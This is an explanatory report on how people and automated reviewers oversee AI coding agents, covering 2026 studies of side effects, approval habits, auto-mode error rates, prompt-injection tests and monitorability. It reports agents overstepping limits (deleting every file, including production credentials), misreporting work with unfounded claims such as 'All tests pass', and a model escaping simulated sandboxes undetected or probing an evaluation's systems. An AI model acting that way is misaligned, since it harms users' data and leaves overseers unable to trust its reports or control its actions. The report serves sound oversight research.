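*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks, each with one test for whether the agent completed the task and another for whether it caused a particular harm. In one task, the agent must write a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again if someone runs it twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. The agents in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for.

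That rate would be much lower in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that led weaker agents to cause harm and kept only the tasks where the search succeeded. Their findings still show that stronger agents make many of the same mistakes, and that a correct result is poor evidence that nothing else went wrong.

Sometimes a review of the finished work comes too late to repair the damage. In a test scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code received a casual request to clean up a folder and deleted every file in it, including the only copy of a production database's credentials. The automatic test still counted the task as a success because the junk files were gone.

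*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents on coding tasks made unintended changes to the body of existing code in up to 59% of cases. A reviewer could see those changes in the code, but might not see the side effects on system tasks, where agents disturbed the working environment in up to 53% of cases, for example by installing packages. Each figure is the maximum for that kind of misbehaviour, not an average.

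### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code say they often approve some types of action without close review, so harm outside the code can escape a human check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 users of coding agents. About half (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

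The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes any developer who often approves even one of the seven types of action in the survey with little thought. Across all respondents, the share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Approving a web search with little thought may be sensible, but doing the same for access to a password file is riskier, and a code review would not reveal that access.

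Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review the actions they approved less closely. They were also no more likely to use safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, so they did not seem to be making up for the lost scrutiny. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved.

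In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line code review could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most had no routine way to discover afterwards that an agent had deleted a database.

These are all self-reports about the past month, and people may disagree about what counts as careful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their thoroughness an average of 3.5 out of 5 on tasks where they missed the defect. The survey also left out allow-lists. A developer who has exempted harmless commands sees riskier prompts than one who has not, so their answers are not directly comparable.

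### Showing people what the agent did

Better records might help reviewers notice side effects, but the record most people see now is the agent's own closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of more than 5,000 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims, which together referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the types of action.

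All summaries leave things out, but some of these also made claims that had no basis. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when the log contained no test run. When agents had departed from their plan, their messages also tended to match the plan more closely than the work they had done. In the invoice task, such a message would describe the date fix and leave out the database.

Complete logs have the opposite problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. In the first study, participants had the agent's standard record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12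 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the main steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

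| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

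In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and tested this version against the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and two of every four were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked version and 73% with the standard display. The published averages imply that participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with both versions, 13 of 24, and that the difference came from two right answers they rejected when using the standard display.

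Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so faster with the new version, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and repeated the agent's own claims in them, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met received a green tick, which may have added to the false confidence. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in finding errors.

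Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *From Watching to Steering*, in which 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about parts of coding agents' runs. They answered 95% correctly with a diagram of the steps and 76% with the ordinary log, and the diagram more than halved the time they took. But each question directed them to something specific, such as the location or cause of an error. A developer who returns to a finished run has no such question and may not suspect that anything went wrong.

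How a record is organised also matters when software reads it. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Luo, Gao and colleagues gave AI reviewers the full log of how an agent had written some code. The reviewers opened about a tenth of the log, and the share of known problems they found rose only from 23% to 26%. The share reached 30% when they first turned the log into a short list of questions, each linked to evidence. The study covered only faults in the code, so it doesn't show whether the same method would reveal a deleted file.

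### Which harms a final review can catch

Review at the end works best for faults that are in the code and do no damage before release. For other harms, the reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions, and some damage will be permanent by then:

| Harm | Visible in the finished code? | What the reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong total in an untested case | Yes, but easy to miss | Fix it before release |
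| An edit that nobody asked for | Yes | Reverse it |
| A password sent outside | No | Change the password, if a record reveals the leak |
| A file deleted outside version control | No | Restore it, if a backup exists |
| A message sent to a customer | No | Send a correction |

A better record would help most with the leaked password. A developer who learned of the leak the same afternoon could replace the password, perhaps before anyone misused it. They would also learn from the record that the test database was gone, but they could not restore it without a backup.

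*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system whose reports might suit this purpose. For one command, it reduced 165 kilobytes of raw trace to a 3.4-kilobyte report. The reports list lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, and successful reads of password files, even if the command did nothing else after the read. The system produces each report so that the command can be approved or rejected before it takes effect, but an agent's developer could compile a similar list for a whole run and attach it to the pull request.

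To test whether a short list of a run's effects helps reviewers, researchers could randomly assign developers to three groups that review the same finished runs. All would see the code changes and the agent's closing message. One group would also receive the full log, and another the list of effects. Most runs would be harmless, but each developer would eventually review one with a planted side effect, such as a deleted file, and one with a silent defect in the code. The researchers would ask only whether the developer would merge the change and whether anything else needed attention. About 100 developers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%.

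Afterwards, the researchers would ask each developer whether the agent had deleted anything outside version control. If a developer could answer only when asked, the record was usable but nothing had prompted them to check it, so they would need an alert. A developer who still couldn't answer would need a clearer record. The silent defects would serve as a control, because a list of deleted files and network connections should not help anyone find a mistake in the code. If the group with the list also caught more of these defects, the list might have made people more careful in general, and that effect could fade as they got used to it.

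## Whether automated checks and advance rules do better

The deletion of a database has to be stopped before it happens, because reviewing the finished work comes too late. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than people did. Harmful actions in real work are often less obvious than these, and an attacker may have prompted some of them. People can also settle some decisions before the run begins by writing rules.

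### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement also covers real use of Claude Code in May and June. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that let the company use their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

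Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. The invented numbers below reproduce both percentages without any difference in safety:

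| | Sessions | Flagged | Seriously harmful | Share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 100,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |

This could happen if longer, more autonomous sessions set off more flags. If manual sessions set off more, the true gap would be larger than the reported one. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions and flags in each mode.

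People in auto mode had also chosen it, since manual approval was still the default in May and June. They may have been more experienced or given the agent riskier work. The manual sessions probably also included actions that nobody approved, because many users had written rules that let commands run without a prompt. Some of the 6.3% may therefore reflect loose rules rather than careless approvals. That would still favour auto mode, which suspends the loosest rules, but it would be weaker evidence about human judgment.

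Using a model as the grader could exaggerate the gap if the grader and auto mode's reviewer miss the same kinds of harm. In auto mode, the reviewer would block the harms that both recognise, and the grader would overlook most of the rest. In manual sessions, the recognisable harms would still happen, and the grader would count them. The announcement reports no human check of the grades.

### Errors on less obvious actions

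According to Anthropic's March 2026 article, the first version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such overreach could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. That is the kind a reviewer most needs to catch when no person is checking.

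In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks for a pull request to be cleaned up, for example, has not given permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

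Anthropic also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The reviewer's quick first check missed 6.6% of the real overreach but flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, which would mean three or four needless blocks in a session of 40 calls. The second check reduces needless blocks to about one per six sessions but raises the miss rate to 17%.

Even so, false alarms may outnumber real catches. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 calls contain ten harmful ones. The reviewer would block about eight of those, along with about 40 harmless calls. The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence of how much harm was prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At the March error rate, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in about 15% of 40-call sessions.

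The independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* was much harder. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 server administration requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never go to the reviewer.

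The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it distinguished between them about as well as random blocking would have.

The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder tasks and see no contradiction. They also tested the spring version of the reviewer, which has received more context since then. But vague requests are part of ordinary work, and a misread instruction led to the deleted branches in Anthropic's incident log.

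### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. During the two-week pilot, Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

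The unseen attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the reviewer to them. If the reviewer had started with a 12% miss rate on these too, the two changes would leave it at about 8%, which would mean most of the improvement carried over. However, Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether the improved reviewer blocks more harmless actions, and any reviewer can miss fewer attacks if it blocks more actions overall. Anthropic also warns that 7% should not be taken as the miss rate in ordinary work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

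Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

This result is impressive, but it is very little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly every attempt on their own and left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts.

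In Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded under Full Access and 5.8% under Auto-review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Shortly before publication, according to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The 720 failed attempts cannot establish that. They comprised ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent attacks. Even 72 independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them against the current product. Outside companies ran both tests, but Anthropic,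 which sells the product, commissioned one of them and published the results of both.

The miss rates vary mainly with the difficulty of the cases:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (August) | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Synthetic data leaks (March) | 5.7% | 0.4% of real calls |
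| Real overreach (March) | 17% | 0.4% of real calls |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (April) | 70% | 32% |

### Rules that people write in advance

A fixed rule doesn't require guessing what the user meant, and it works equally well at any hour. But it protects users only if they write rules clear enough to determine whether an action is allowed. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant handled their inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

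One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the ten that a model referred to them. A third group set four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Actions outside those categories ran automatically, and all of them were necessary.

| | Person decides every action | Model decides when to ask | Person writes rules |
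|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rules and the model was about 15 points, but was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

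The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The rules sent 199 of the 245 instances of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). People who decided every action approved only 40% of the instances of overreach they faced.

Counting all 245 instances, including those the rules settled, 60% went ahead, so the result can't be explained by cautious participants choosing "never" and being left out of the 67% figure. Recruitment doesn't explain it either. Some of the third group joined late, without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among the people who joined before then.

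Yan's data do not show why these people approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed anything unwanted. When asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, participants still approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

The categories were also broad, so a ban on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport. Breadth does not explain the rules on private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked only overreach. But participants could not know that when they wrote the rule, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

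The model in the second group flagged every instance of overreach but could not refuse any, so the 53.9% reflects how people answered its prompts. If it had refused all ten actions it flagged, it would have prevented all the overreach but also blocked three of the 11 necessary actions. This suggests that passing a suspicious action to a person can be less safe than blocking it, although these were fixed decisions on a single scripted day and don't establish a general catch rate.

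Participants had no real money or messages at stake. Yan also defined overreach by the task, and participants may have welcomed some of it, such as the call to confirm their flight. Still, the result complements what Anthropic found in its users' settings, where many developers had written rules that allowed almost any command. Yan's participants wrote rules that decided almost nothing. Yan suggests that software could use a person's repeated answers to propose a narrower rule for them to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown to let the person cancel.

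Rules in plain language also need a model to identify which tools delete things or spend money. Yan built a prototype and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% of the others. When it classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its answer about the type of action varied for five of them. A rule that names an exact command avoids this uncertainty but misses other commands with the same effect, as the rule against `rm` did.

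### Supervisors that correct the agent

A supervisor could also replace a bad action with a better one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five AI models as supervisors on 87 recorded runs from a simulated online retailer, where agents issued refunds and handled product recalls. Sixty-two of the runs would fail without intervention, but the supervisor did not know which. Before each irreversible action, it saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it, with only one replacement allowed per run.

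The researchers then restored the simulation to that moment. They let the original agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its own, and took the difference in success rates. This avoids crediting a supervisor when the agent would have recovered anyway.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on good runs |
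|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run and left most good runs alone, but they rescued fewer than half of the failing runs. Choosing the right correction was harder than noticing that a run needed one.

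A model that was good at explaining a failure was not always as good at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol's correction raised success by 45 points when it saw a whole failed run and knew that the run had failed, but by 31 points when it supervised live. During live supervision, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The three other models tested in both roles showed no reliable difference between the two roles. A company choosing a supervisor should test it on live runs.

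The agents were small models making honest mistakes in one simulated business, so the results do not show how the same supervisors would handle a frontier agent or one trying to deceive them. Most of the successful runs also came from a stronger agent than the failed runs did, so supervisors could have simply been recognising the weaker agents. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

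### Shared blind spots

Having one model review another may add less protection than it appears to. Both models have probably learned from similar data, and in Claude Code and Codex they usually come from the same company. If the agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy because of its name, the reviewer may make the same mistake.

For honest mistakes, *ReplayRCA* offers some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failed runs, and it was also nearly as good as the best supervisor. Evidently, a model can notice and correct many mistakes by another copy of itself. It may have helped that DeepSeek wrote an average of 8,660 tokens (pieces of text) per decision as a supervisor, far more than most of the other supervisors.

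When Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair the 62 failed runs afterwards, there were five that no model could repair. Some runs contained several separate mistakes that no single correction could fix, so five is not a count of the models' shared blind spots.

An agent that tries to avoid detection is harder to monitor. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes using one frontier model to monitor another as typical. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

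In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

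That monitor resembles auto mode's reviewer, which also judges actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access only to a model's reasoning significantly outperformed monitors with access only to its actions. But Anthropic found that, for overreach, showing its reviewer the agent's messages and tool output made the reviewer worse. These results can both be right, because a model that plans to break a rule may reveal the plan in its reasoning, whereas an overeager agent treats its action as justified and argues for it.

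Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes.

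AISI's experiments show what models can do when instructed, but they do not measure how often models evade monitors in ordinary work. Anthropic said in March that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. For someone using a coding agent today, an agent that wrongly believes it has permission is probably a more common danger than one that deliberately evades review. But a reviewer that is good at catching honest mistakes may still miss a capable agent that is trying to get past it.

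### Layers and fixed limits

Supporters of automated review answer that nobody should depend on the reviewer alone. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get through.

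A fixed limit usually does better because it does not interpret the action. Narrow credentials, for example, can block a deletion even if it looks reasonable to both the agent and the model checking it. Ordinary security alarms can help in the same way. During an AISI evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's own systems. According to AISI, a security alert revealed the attempt, and no damage followed.

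Fixed limits also have weaknesses. AISI's experiment shows that capable models can get out of poorly built sandboxes, so a limit that held last year's agents needs to be tested against this year's. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that containment without detection is not enough, because people can't contain what they can't see. A sandbox also can't protect the test database in the invoice task, so a reviewer is still useful there.

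### Who checks the reviewer

Users quickly notice when an automated reviewer blocks a harmless action, because their work stops, but they may never find out when it allows a harmful one. A company that adjusts its reviewer in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. To correct for this, someone has to examine a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed, or plant harmful ones and count how many it stops.

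A second model could do some of this work, but someone has to check that model too. AISI uses a model to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its researchers tested the model on cases that people had found by hand, and they treat its counts as a minimum because it may still miss some. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

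Outsiders also have trouble testing the real product. *Ajar* (2026) measured auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic neither offers the reviewer separately nor releases its source. The agent had to propose each action, so the results leave out any actions it declined to propose. When the request was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because the reviewer took the message as permission. *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its results are better evidence about the design than about the product developers use.

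The best independent evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned consenting users' sessions to manual approval or auto mode, with experts judging the harm without knowing the mode. If one session in 100 were flagged in each mode, Anthropic's percentages would imply serious unrequested harm in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. A trial would need about 45,000 sessions per mode for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Anthropic has analysed several hundred thousand sessions in a single study, so a trial of this size is realistic, but outside auditors would need access to the records.

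A smaller test could target the reviewer's known weakness, its judgment of permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the requested action the same and changes only the evidence that someone authorised it. A reviewer that recognises dangerous commands but ignores consent would give the same answer every time and fail some cases. A reviewer that accepts only one form of permission would also fail, because permission often takes different forms in the lawful cases.

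Researchers could use the same cases to measure shared blind spots by giving them to reviewers from several companies. If two reviewers missed the same actions more often than chance would predict, the second would add less protection than its own miss rate suggests. Researchers would have to keep the cases private and repeat the test with every major release, since companies change both agents and reviewers within months.
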